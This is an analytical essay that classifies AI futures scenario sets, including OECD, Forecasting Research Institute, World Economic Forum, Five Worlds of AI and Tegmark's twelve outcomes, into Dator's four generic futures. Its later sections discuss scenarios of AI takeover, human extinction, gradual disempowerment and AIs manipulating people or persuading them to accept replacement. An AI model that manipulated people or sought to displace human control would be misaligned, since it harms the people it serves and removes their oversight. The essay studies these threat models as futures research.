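The five scenarios include four cases of continued growth and one transformation, the same split as in the British set of 2026. The ten endings cover all four classes, with six cases of continued growth, one collapse, one discipline and two transformations.

Both new classes come from the Arms race scenario. When the storyline splits in mid-2028, the two countries are hostile but their economies still work. One ending leads to war and the other to a truce with heavy restrictions, so a single code for the whole scenario could not cover both.

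Counting the endings seems right, since the Centre for Future Generations itself describes the set as ten visions of the future in a longer commentary. But the count is only useful if people read all ten. Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, summarises all five scenarios for a wider audience but names only the endings of Take-off and Big AI, so someone relying on that summary would see two transformations and two versions of continued growth. Wolf also treats each pair of endings as an optimistic and a pessimistic outcome, which doesn't suit Arms race, where the alternative to war is a lasting threat of war.

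The full coverage also depends on a debatable code. "Hot war" is the only ending coded as collapse, and it stops while the fighting is still going on. Taiwan's chip factories are in flames, both sides have hit data centres, and the United States has threatened to treat further attacks on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. Continued growth is clearly the wrong code, but the ending doesn't show food shortages or failing governments, so a strict coder might choose "other". That would leave collapse empty unless the same coder also moved "Loss of control" there because the human population has fallen by more than 95%. But transformation seems the better code for that ending, because a new civilisation has replaced the human one.

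Two endings change category when they are classified by what happens to the AI sector instead of society. "A bright winter" moves from continued growth to collapse, and "Unstable pause" moves from continued growth to discipline because companies are not allowed to sell their best products. The tally changes from six, one, one and two to a more even four, two, two and two, probably because the Centre chose variables that describe the AI industry. The Centre explored what could happen to AI quite thoroughly, but society continues to grow in most of its endings.

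A coder who mixed the two levels could also hide a gap. If "Hot war" counted as "other", somebody might still claim that the set covered collapse because of the share crash in "A bright winter". But a government preparing for a breakdown of society would learn very little from a fall in AI shares.

"Silicon blackmail" is similarly hard to code because its outcome differs by region. American growth rises by about one percentage point while Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running. Continued growth is the best code for the world as a whole, but an EU official might reasonably code the same ending as a European collapse, at least under the milder Houston definition.

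Neither transformation leaves people firmly in charge. In "The cognitive revolution", governments keep some control and AI systems regularly consult humans, but the systems no longer act only in human interests. The set therefore lacks a clear example of a society that AI has transformed but humans still direct, unless "Licensed utopia" counts as one.

### Whether international agreement amounts to discipline

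Several endings include international agreements on AI, but an agreement fits discipline only if its parties deliberately give up some growth, rather than just making growth safer.

In Diplomacy, the most safety-conscious American company calls for a ban on models above a certain level of capability, including those that companies use internally. The American and Chinese leaders refuse to go that far. They restrict public releases and ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, but both countries keep developing stronger systems in private.

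"Licensed utopia" has the most elaborate agreement. Its treaty limits how capable private companies' models may be, and member countries review the limit every year. Licensed companies pay a 25% tax on AI, which the treaty countries share out according to population and development needs. Fair distribution is one of the values that can define a disciplined society. But the countries raise the limit after a year, and growth accelerates from 4–5% in developed countries to 7% worldwide, so this ending is managed growth overseen by inspectors.

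"Unstable pause" comes closer to discipline. By 2031, wide use of the best systems could bring enormous economic growth, and only the agreement prevents it. The two governments are giving up real benefits for safety. But they restrict only what companies may release, not what they may build, and secret progress keeps accelerating. Both militaries also hope to gain an advantage from the secret projects. Society as a whole hasn't reorganised around restraint, so discipline is only the second-best code.

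The best example is in Arms race, where few readers would look for it. In its "Multipolar world" ending, auditors can't easily tell ordinary commercial use of AI from secret training for military purposes. Governments therefore choose to restrict commercial AI severely to preserve a truce that might prevent nuclear war, even though markets fall and the economy loses most of what AI could have contributed.

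It is a grim and incomplete form of discipline. The two powers pause only some of their military programmes, and they hope tamper-proof chips will let them relax the restrictions within a few years. A coder who gave more weight to the market crash and the constant threat of attack might code it as collapse. That would leave the discipline class empty, unless the coder also moved "Unstable pause" or "The cognitive revolution" into it.

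In the Centre for Future Generations' first version, the arms race led to open conflict. The Centre added the "Multipolar world" ending after experts suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff. Because of this outside criticism, the Centre filled one of Dator's classes that its original method had left empty, although nobody was checking for those classes.

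The method made strict restraint easy to overlook. One of the nine yes-or-no questions was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, had adopted a binding agreement on AI. The answer was "yes" whether the agreement confined the development of powerful models to designated international companies or banned it altogether, even though licensing could produce "Licensed utopia" and a ban could produce a disciplined society. When the authors wrote a storyline around a broad treaty, they chose the licensing version.

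The Centre for Future Generations might defend leaving out a ban on the grounds that it would be hard to enforce. In its background notes, it argues that developers could split training between data centres or hide it in encrypted systems, and that rivals wouldn't trust each other's inspectors. These are serious difficulties, but a licensing treaty has them too, because inspectors would still have to find unlicensed projects as well as monitor the licensed ones. If "Licensed utopia" is plausible enough to include, difficulty of enforcement can't be the whole reason for leaving out a ban.

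### The claim that business as usual is impossible

The Centre for Future Generations lists "there is no business-as-usual scenario" among its five main conclusions from the set. This seems to contradict a tally that counts six of the ten endings as continued growth. FoAM's *four generic futures*, a page of notes on Dator's method, even uses "business as usual" as its short description of the continued-growth class.

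The phrase has a different meaning in each use. The think tank means that work, education and culture won't stay as they are, because even today's AI can change them. Its commentary mentions AI systems that outperform doctors at diagnosis, strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, and the language-learning company Duolingo, whose teams must show that AI can't do a job before they hire a person. These are real disruptions, but they all happen within the present economic system, where workers have long gone on strike over companies' efforts to cut costs. Continued growth in Dator's sense can include a great deal of upheaval, as long as the system keeps expanding along its present lines.

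The claim is too strong even in the think tank's own sense. By the end of "A bright winter", people see AI as just another tool, and most have had time to get used to it. Wolf calls Plateau the least disruptive path but notes that AI still changes work and institutions significantly. A reader could fairly call that ending business as usual with better software.

The heading above the claim uses the more careful word "unlikely" for non-disruptive scenarios. But the authors decided not to estimate how likely their scenarios were, so this conclusion rests instead on the separate argument that current AI is powerful enough to change society once people use it widely.

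The Centre for Future Generations warns that policymakers underestimate how strongly society might resist AI, and that a backlash could block even beneficial uses. Its Diplomacy scenario includes the beginnings of such resistance. Millions of "AI-refusers" hold technology-free gatherings and support businesses that promise human-only service, and their concerns start to influence European policy. They then disappear from the storyline, and neither ending shows what would happen if they won.

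## AI scenario sets built on the speed of progress

The speed of AI progress is one of the two variables in the Centre for Future Generations' set. Three other sets, all looking ahead to 2030, depend on it even more. The OECD's four scenarios, published in February 2026, are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The Forecasting Research Institute uses three, for slow, moderate and rapid progress. The World Economic Forum's four scenarios about jobs, published in January 2026, combine the speed of AI progress with the skills of the workforce.

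### What varies in each set

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI systems can do and very little else. It scores AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. It also estimates the longest task that AI could complete in more than half of attempts in mid-2030, with length measured by the time a human expert would need.

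| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software task in mid-2030 | Score for problem solving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Stalls | Stops at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | 2 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 |
| Progress Continues | Keeps doubling at the same rate | 24 days | 4 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month | 5 |

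Each of the nine scores rises or stays the same from one scenario to the next, because Hobbs and colleagues hold AI's profile of strengths and weaknesses roughly constant, so that it stays better at language than at handling objects. They relax this assumption in eight variants. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems are creative and good at checking their own reasoning but can't durably learn anything new. These systems score higher on creativity than those in Progress Slows but lower on social interaction, so the variant can't be ranked on a scale from slow to fast progress. The variants are closer to real alternatives than the four main scenarios are, though they too are only about AI.

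*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the three scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. The moderate scenario lies between them.

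The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) arranges four scenarios in a 2×2 matrix, in which AI advances either exponentially or incrementally and AI skills are either widespread or limited among workers. AI improves in all four scenarios, and AI companies lose value in both of the incremental ones. Unlike the other two sets, this one describes a society, so a reader can code it.

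| Scenario | AI progress and skills | Society in 2030 | Code | Other plausible code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential, widespread | World growth is close to 10% a year, and some workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees" | Continued growth | Transformation |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential, limited | Technology does more than half of all tasks, unemployment spikes and wages fall | Continued growth | Collapse |
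| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental, widespread | People work alongside AI, and productivity rises steadily | Continued growth | None |
| Stalled Progress | Incremental, limited | Growth is patchy, living costs rise and wages erode | Other (stagnation of society) | Continued growth |

The Age of Displacement is the hardest to code. Productivity and profits surge, but poverty reaches a historic level and some companies leave their decisions entirely to AI. Governments still collect taxes and provide services, though with difficulty. The Forum lists a breakdown of society's foundations among the scenario's top risks but doesn't describe one happening, much as the British officials ended their Take-Off scenario just before the disaster.

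None of the four scenarios fits Discipline, whichever codes a reader prefers, because nobody in them decides to give up growth. In The Age of Displacement, some governments try to restrict AI, but competition makes the restrictions untenable. In Stalled Progress, regulators tighten their rules, and the Forum suggests that slower progress could give countries time to coordinate.

### Dator's rule and the needs of forecasters

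Dator's rule is that high, medium and low versions of the same variables do not count as different alternatives. Under that rule, the OECD's main scenarios amount to one alternative at four speeds, and the Forecasting Research Institute's amount to one at three speeds. The objection applies only partly to the World Economic Forum's scenarios, because their second variable changes the kind of society that results. The same exponential progress leads to new occupations in one scenario and to mass unemployment in another.

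The speed scenarios look more like stages of a single path than Dator's classes do, because AI normally has to pass through the lower levels of ability to reach the higher ones. Dator's classes can also follow one another, as when his self-sufficient communities emerge from a dark age, but they can do so in any order. Hobbs and colleagues come close to conceding that their scenarios are stages. They write that all of them could occur on different timescales, and that some of the experts they consulted expect fairly slow progress until 2030 but AI at the Progress Accelerates level in later decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) similarly describes asking the panel when the rapid scenario would arrive.

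For a forecasting survey, though, a single scale is an advantage. In December 2030 a panel can look at what AI does and choose the closest of three descriptions. It would have much more trouble agreeing on whether society had become disciplined, since coders can disagree about that even when they have a complete scenario to read. Dator allows that prediction may work for narrow, near-term questions like this one, so it seems unfair to fault the survey for not doing what his workshops do.

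It is fairer to judge a forecasting set by whether its categories cover the whole scale, including both ends, and the survey does less well on this test. A critical post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), calls even the slowest scenario "extremely aggressive". The critic wanted the lowest option to describe little or only modest progress in AI. The complaint about pace is somewhat weaker now because AI has kept improving. But a panelist who expects AI to stall still has to choose "slow", which is also the answer of someone who expects steady, unspectacular progress.

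The OECD paper can't claim the same exemption from Dator's rule, because its scenarios aren't for forecasting. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to them and want governments to use them as a baseline for policy. They also say that the set isn't exhaustive. It could still serve as half of a good scenario set. A ministry could take each level of AI and ask what society would be like under each of Dator's four classes, which gives 16 combinations. With AI at the Progress Continues level, for example:

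- the economy might simply keep growing;
- automated cyberattacks might destroy the banking system and cause a collapse;
- voters might decide to keep AI out of most jobs and accept lower incomes;
- AI might take over so much work that people no longer earn a living from wages.

A ministry that used only the four speeds would be preparing for four kinds of AI in a society that nobody had described.

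### Two kinds of stagnation

The OECD's Progress Stalls and the World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress describe different futures, so coding scenarios by title would wrongly group them together. In the OECD's scenario, AI stops improving soon after 2025, while companies continue to adopt the systems they already have. In the Forum's, AI continues to improve, but economic growth stalls because workers lack the skills to use it.

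A stall in AI capability needn't stop society from growing. Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall in their scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, though the number of people flying kept increasing. Özcan and colleagues tell a similar story about AI in the better ending of Plateau, and in Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science combines slower AI progress with modest economic growth.

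So "AI stagnates" isn't enough information to classify a society. It also matters why AI stopped and what happened to everything else.

| What happens | Class of society |
| --- | --- |
| AI reaches technical limits, and the economy keeps growing | Continued growth |
| Governments stop AI on purpose and accept slower growth | Discipline |
| A war or an economic crash ends AI research and breaks society down | Collapse |
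| The economy stops growing without a breakdown or a decision, whatever AI does | Other (stagnation of society) |

Progress Stalls could belong in several of these rows. Hobbs and colleagues mainly attribute the stall to technical limits, but they add that investment might run out, that a cautious public might hold AI back, or that policy might stall it "deliberately or unintentionally". Restraint appears in the OECD set, but only as one possible cause of weak AI. The set still lacks a discipline scenario, because Hobbs and colleagues don't describe the society that would choose restraint or what it would give up.

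Of the three sets, only the World Economic Forum's contains a society that stops growing, and that classification is debatable. The Forum writes that structural constraints are "stalling growth, resilience and societal progress", which supports the code in the table. But it also describes growth as patchy, with gains in a few leading sectors, and lists economic stagnation as a risk. A strict coder could call this weak continued growth, in which case none of the three sets would contain a stagnant society.

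Stalled Progress is also very different from the "flat" images that Dator set aside. In the Forum's scenario, inequality widens, displaced workers move into worse jobs, and people lose trust in institutions. The scenario ends in 2030, and an economy that is stuck then might recover two years later. Dator would probably regard it as a society waiting for renewed growth. A flat future would have to show a society that did not change for decades, and none of the three sets extends that far.

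Stagnation of society should therefore stay under "other" as a family of its own, because growth has ended without anyone choosing to end it. The Houston collapse category can include it, but the tally would then group a decade without growth with the ruin of a country.

### The capability stall and the evidence from 2026

Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025, and part of their slowest scenario, Progress Stalls, is already out of date. In that scenario, the best AI systems of mid-2030 can complete four-hour software tasks about half the time. According to the METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites, the best models could already complete 12-hour tasks about half the time in February 2026, when the OECD paper came out, so a plateau at the 2025 level is no longer possible for software.

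Progress Slows is also closer than it looks. The OECD's figures fit a doubling every seven months only if a "day" means 24 hours of work, not a working day. At that rate, two hours in late 2025 doubles eight times by mid-2030 to 512 hours, or about 21 days, close to the 24 days in Progress Continues. The two days in Progress Slows would then be 48 hours, only two doublings from 12 hours, and AI would reach 48 hours in the spring of 2027 at the same rate.

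This comparison is rough and covers only software. Progress Stalls also includes estimates of between three and four minutes for using a computer, navigating websites and controlling a simulated robot arm. The February figure doesn't cover any of these tasks. AI could still be stuck at several of those estimates in 2030 while writing large programs unaided.

A stall could also start later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. They report an estimate that developers were increasing the computing power used to train AI to reason roughly tenfold a year, and that this would reach the limit of all available training compute in 2026. After that it could grow only about fourfold a year. Electricity supply might begin to limit the largest training runs around 2030. Both constraints seem more likely to slow progress than to end it, and Hobbs and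 colleagues think some useful new algorithms will probably appear before 2030.

This family of scenarios is therefore still worth including, but new ones should start the plateau at a higher level. An AI that can't get past four-hour tasks remains an assistant whose work somebody has to check several times a day. If AI stopped improving once it could do tasks of a week or a month, companies could spend the following decade reorganising around it, and society might change a great deal after progress had stopped.

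### What the expert percentages measure

Dator holds that all four generic futures are equally probable in the long run, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports unequal probabilities for its three scenarios. The average expert gives slow progress by 2030 a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The average member of the public gives rapid progress 26%.

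Murphy and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the experts' average forecast of 23% at 22.1% to 23.7%. This narrow range reflects how precisely the survey measured the average, not how closely the experts agreed. Across all the survey's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

It's also doubtful that the numbers are probabilities. As the critical post points out, the survey asked what percentage of the panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. The report presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. The institute agreed to add the "best matching" qualification in a later version, but the larger problem is that a share of votes can differ greatly from a probability.

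Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will really be rapid, in which case 90% of the panel will recognise it. If it isn't rapid, the expert expects 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, because some people are easily impressed. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.225

Another expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance, but expects only 70% of the panel to recognise it and just 2% to choose it by mistake:

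0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.224

Both would answer about 22%, although one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. The two quantities are the same only if the whole panel is sure to agree on the right answer. The 23% shows that experts expect a substantial minority of their colleagues to see rapid progress by 2030, but it shouldn't go into a risk calculation as the probability of the event.

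The OECD's consultations produced broadly similar results, though without any numbers. The experts mostly expected AI in 2030 to be at the level described in Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

### Equal probability and coverage

Dator's claim has a problem, but these figures don't refute it. They concern the speed of AI progress by 2030, while his claim is about kinds of society in the long run, and rapid AI progress could occur in any of his four classes.

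One problem with Dator's rule is that the probabilities depend on how many classes there are. With four, each gets 25%. But transformation can reasonably be split into futures where people remain in charge and futures where machines rule, which makes five classes with 20% each. Transformation as a whole then rises from 25% to 40%, and collapse falls from 25% to 20%, although nothing in the world has changed.

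The phrase "in the long run" causes another problem because extinction is permanent, while a growing society can collapse and a collapsed one can recover. If humanity faced a 5% risk of extinction every century, the chance that it had died out would be about 23% after five centuries and 64% after twenty. So even if the four classes were equally likely at some date, they wouldn't stay that way.

Dator's claim makes more sense as a rule for workshops. He concludes from it that all four futures deserve equal consideration, and he has a better reason than equal probability. In his experience, people assume that whatever is happening now will continue. When times are good they don't want to plan for bad ones, and when terrorism dominates the news they expect a future full of terrorism. Estimates made this way are a poor basis for deciding which futures to ignore. Dator doesn't object to all estimates,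 since he asks each group in his instructions how likely its own scenario is.

Coverage is whether a set has a scenario for each kind of future, which is separate from how probable each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's percentages would add up to 100 even if its set left out a kind of future, so the total doesn't show that the set is complete. If a war destroyed most of the world's data centres in 2029, for example, the panel would still have to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress.

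An unlikely class can also matter more than a likely one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 3% chance of a collapse that would cost 100 units of national wealth, and a 28% chance of slow AI progress that would cost 2 units. The expected loss is 3 units from the collapse (0.03 × 100) and 0.56 units from slow progress (0.28 × 2), so the government has more reason to write the collapse scenario.

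Probability becomes relevant after the check, when the authors have to justify an empty class. A very low estimate can be a good reason to leave a class out, provided the estimate is for that class and the damage wouldn't be enormous. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures aren't a reason to omit a collapse or discipline scenario, because the survey question was only about how far AI would advance.

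## Five Worlds of AI and Tegmark's twelve outcomes

Scenarios that end in 2030 can reasonably leave out a posthuman civilisation. Two older lists have no end date, so a short time horizon doesn't justify their omissions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described twelve outcomes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described five in a 2023 blog post. Each list lacks a different one of Dator's classes.

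### A tree with room for everything

Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, took their format from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo about five worlds that could follow from the answers to open problems in complexity theory and cryptography. Their own worlds follow from a short tree of yes-or-no questions:

- Does AI run out of steam fairly soon? If so, the result is AI-Fizzle, in which AI makes people somewhat more productive but, like nuclear power, never fulfils most of its early promise.
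- If AI keeps advancing, does civilisation recognisably continue?
- If civilisation continues, is the change good? If so, the result is Futurama, where AI is a cheap and powerful tool that reduces poverty. If not, it is AI-Dystopia, where much the same technology brings mass surveillance and huge job losses, and enriches a tiny elite.
- If civilisation doesn't recognisably continue, do the machines treat people well? If so, the result is Singularia, where AIs act like benevolent gods. If not, it is Paperclipalypse, named after a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone who is in the way.

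Every future has to go one way or the other at each question, so the tree covers every future. But each branch includes many futures besides the one Aaronson and Barak describe. They explain AI-Fizzle mainly by data and computing becoming so expensive that humans remain the better choice for most jobs. The same branch also includes a treaty that stops AI research and a nuclear war that kills everyone before AI gets very far, so very different futures count as the same world.

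The tree has no question about whether people chose to stop. Aaronson and Barak note that many would blame politics more than technology for the fate of nuclear power, and wonder whether AI could also "fizzle by political fiat", but they leave the question open and turn to costs. When they discuss regulation, they write that if Paperclipalypse were near, perhaps only a worldwide ban enforced by armies could prevent it. They treat the ban as a remedy and don't describe the society that would live under it.

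Adding the question to the AI-Fizzle branch would distinguish a treaty from a technical limit. It would be useful on the other branches too, because a society could let AI develop as far as it does in Futurama and then forbid anything stronger.

| World | Code | Other plausible code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Fizzle | Continued growth | Discipline, if politics stops AI |
| Futurama | Continued growth | Transformation |
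| AI-Dystopia | Continued growth | Transformation |
| Singularia | Transformation | None |
| Paperclipalypse | Collapse | Transformation |

Futurama could count as a transformation because Aaronson and Barak compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which replaced an older kind of society. Continued growth fits better, since people in Futurama use AI as they use cars and computers today. With these codes, discipline is the only class left empty.

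Aaronson and Barak say they aren't trying to be exhaustive, and readers soon suggested additions. The physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the world of cyborgs was. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considered life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. Almost any suggestion fits somewhere in a tree this broad, so it is hard for a reader to show that something is missing.

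Aaronson also suggested in the comments that the worlds lie on a continuum, so that an extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia and an extreme AI-Dystopia is Paperclipalypse. Impagliazzo's worlds, by contrast, are based on mutually exclusive mathematical statements. If Aaronson is right, the five worlds come from two variables, how much AI changes the world and whether the change is good. Dator's rules for a good set of futures don't allow a set to be built from either variable.

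### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

Tegmark works with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Conn (2017) summarised each of his outcomes in a sentence or two in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, on the institute's website, and the codes below are based on those summaries. "Uploads" are human minds copied into computers.

| Outcome | What happens | Code | Other plausible code |
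| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | Transformation | None |
| Benevolent Dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Transformation | Discipline |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and share a guaranteed income | Transformation | Discipline |
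| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents anyone from building another; technology stops advancing for good | Transformation | Discipline |
| Protector God | A hidden AI makes people happy while they feel in control | Transformation | Continued growth |
| Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use it to create immense wealth | Transformation | Continued growth |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humanity | Collapse | Transformation |
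| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | Transformation | Collapse |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Transformation | Collapse |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain AI research | Discipline | Continued growth |
| Reversion | Society returns to pre-technological life, in the style of the Amish | Discipline | Collapse |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out from other causes before it builds a superintelligence | Collapse | None |

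Tegmark's twelve outcomes include eight transformations, two collapses, two cases of discipline and no continued growth. They therefore give restraint more attention than most later sets do. His surveillance state uses police power to prevent superintelligence, while the society in Reversion gives up the technology needed to build it. Gatekeeper could be a third form of discipline, because its creators design an AI to enforce the limit on superintelligence, but it counts here as a transformation because cyborgs exist and robots nearly as intelligent as people are common.

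The code for 1984 is disputable, since the state bans only some research and the rest of the economy might grow. But giving up superintelligence for ever is a large sacrifice, and this society reorganises itself to enforce the ban. Reversion would count as a collapse if a disaster had forced people back to simpler technology. All these forms of restraint are rather grim or extreme, and the list has no democracy that bans superintelligence but otherwise lives much as people do now.

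Tegmark's list also has no ordinary continuation. In each of the three outcomes that rule out superintelligence, something drastic prevents it: a police state, a return to pre-technological life or extinction. AI never simply proves too difficult, or becomes a useful tool and develops no further. Protector God might look ordinary to the people living in it, many of whom doubt that the AI exists, but an almost all-powerful machine is secretly looking after them. Enslaved God leaves humans in charge, but with technology that Conn calls unimaginable. A reader could fill the gap by recoding either of these or 1984 as a continuation, though none of them is a convincing example of the present system carrying on.

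The omission makes sense in a book about the consequences of superhuman AI, but less so if readers use the list to cover the whole long-run future. If superintelligence took another two centuries to build, several generations would live in a class of future that the list lacks. Three of the Five Worlds belong to that class, while Tegmark's list includes the discipline class, which the Five Worlds lack.

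### How the lists have aged

Tegmark's list predates ChatGPT, and Aaronson and Barak published theirs about five months after ChatGPT's release. None of the three seems to have published a revised version. The Future of Life Institute still had Tegmark's twelve outcomes on its website in August 2026.

Aaronson used the tree again in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, but changed what counted as a fizzle. He said language models might be as transformative as the Internet even in this "ultra-conservative scenario". A year earlier, a change comparable to the information revolution had belonged in Futurama, so the border between the two worlds had moved. His new AI-Fizzle also assumed that nobody would turn language models into stable agents that pursue goals in the real world. METR's figures for long software tasks show that this assumption has held up poorly.

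The forecasting site Metaculus turned the five worlds into a forecasting question, a use they weren't designed for. In *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), it asks people to divide 100% among the five worlds, with the answer due in 2050. The 230 forecasters gave Futurama 27.1%, AI-Dystopia 24.7%, Singularia 20%, Paperclipalypse 16.5% and AI-Fizzle 11.8%. There is no "other" option, so someone who expects a treaty to stop AI has to assign that probability to one of the five, most likely AI-Fizzle, where it looks like a forecast of technical failure.

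### When machines flourish and humans die out

In both lists, the hardest scenarios to code are those in which machines replace humanity. They could be coded either way under Dator's 2009 definitions, which place human extinction under collapse and "posthuman" life under transformation. His reading list likewise puts Bill Joy's essay "Why the future doesn't need us" under collapse and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under transformation. Both works are about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, but Joy fears that these will make humans extinct, while Kurzweil looks forward to people merging with their machines.

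Dator may have separated them by whether the author welcomed the change, but that would fit poorly with his rule that no class is good or bad in itself. Separating them by what happens to people seems more consistent.

Dator's recent writing leans towards transformation. In a 2025 essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, he describes human and artificial intelligence as passing steps in evolution, with no "better" or "worse" to it. Markwell, writing about Dator's book *Living Make-Belief*, says Dator sees AIs as humanity's new children. The roboticist Hans Moravec had a similar idea. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, he writes that humanity's "own artificial progeny" will take its place, and that this won't be oblivion.

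A 2023 article in Salon offers two useful terms for this problem. "Terminal extinction" means that *Homo sapiens* dies out, and "final extinction" means that it also leaves no successor. The article applies the terms to a biologically and technologically enhanced species, but they work for AI too.

A coder could use at least three different rules. One is to code every human extinction as collapse. Another is to reserve collapse for futures in which no civilisation of any kind continues. A third is to look at who is in charge, with transformation if machines have taken over and collapse if nobody is left to run anything. The rules agree about some futures but not others:

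| Future | By human survival | By continuity of civilisation | By who is in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conquerors | Collapse | Transformation, if the AI builds a civilisation | Transformation |
| Descendants | Collapse | Transformation | Transformation |
| Zookeeper | Transformation | Transformation | Transformation |
| Paperclipalypse | Collapse | Collapse, if the AI builds nothing of value | Transformation |
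| Self-destruction | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |

Tegmark's list includes a collapse under all three rules, because Self-destruction always counts as one. The number of collapses varies from one to three, depending on the rule. Five Worlds of AI has only one candidate for a collapse, Paperclipalypse. The rule about who is in charge classifies that world as a transformation, which leaves the collapse class empty even though every human dies in Paperclipalypse. This is a good reason not to use that rule for the main code.

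The continuity rule requires a judgement about the inner lives of machines. Isaac Grosof, a reader, argued in the comments on the Five Worlds post that Singularia should mean a future in which beings of some kind, human or not, live interesting and joyful lives. By that definition, Descendants might belong in Singularia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in the same comments that the AI in Paperclipalypse could have thousands of small desires instead of one strange goal and still create nothing of value. An outsider might find it very hard to tell a dead world full of complicated machinery from a flourishing one.

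Whether humans survive is a much easier test to apply, but it puts Descendants in the same class as a nuclear war. A compromise is to ask whether humanity willingly handed over to its successors or was killed. A willing handover counts as a transformation, since Dator describes transformation as humanity changing into something else, while a massacre counts as a collapse regardless of what the killers build afterward. The codes in the table of Tegmark's outcomes follow this rule.

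The compromise also has a weakness. According to Conn, the AIs in Descendants make people see them as worthy heirs. An AI that can do this might persuade people to accept almost anything, including their own replacement, so a suspicious coder could reasonably classify the outcome as collapse. It therefore helps to record separately whether any humans are alive at the end, since that is clear even when the class is not.

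### Collapse by slow erosion

Aaronson and Barak write that in Paperclipalypse the AI might decide to kill everyone within milliseconds, without first killing "merely" a few thousand people and raising the alarm. Several researchers have since described much slower disasters. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, summarises two of them.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 version starts with harms that society could survive one at a time. AI assistants manipulate people, security threats multiply, surveillance spreads and trust declines, the economy becomes unstable, and governments or companies violate people's rights. Each harm weakens the institutions that would normally deal with the others. People adjust to each small deterioration until a chain of failures causes an irreversible collapse.

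In a paper from the same year, Kulveit and colleagues describe another slow process, "gradual disempowerment". AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material changes the culture, and AI runs the state without much democratic participation. The state remains effective, so nothing necessarily breaks down. This future is best coded as a transformation with machines in charge, while Kasirzadeh's is a collapse. Both develop slowly enough that they could count as continued growth for years before reaching those endings.

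Jedlička's main objection is that the harms in these scenarios reinforce one another while people hardly resist. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. If AI made some groups rich and others useless, "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" might fight for control of the state. The outcome would probably also differ between the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ.

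These examples suggest that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. The critique is a better reason to add scenarios than to drop the gradual ones. Successful resistance might lead to discipline, and a violent struggle might cause a collapse before AI became very powerful.

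Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI to arrive. It works like a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail, even if the bank was sound.

Neither list has a good place for a slow collapse. AI-Dystopia includes several of Kasirzadeh's harms, but civilisation has to continue in a recognisable form in that world. If the harms did destroy civilisation, the tree would lead to Paperclipalypse, which is described as the work of a superintelligence that no longer needs humans. Aaronson's continuum allows for something between the two worlds, and he and Barak say that humanity could move from one world to another, but they don't describe such a path. One commenter objected to the continuum because preventing AI-Dystopia requires completely different measures from preventing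 Paperclipalypse. Preventing a slow collapse would also require different measures from preventing Paperclipalypse, because safeguards against a hostile superintelligence wouldn't restore trust in courts or banks.

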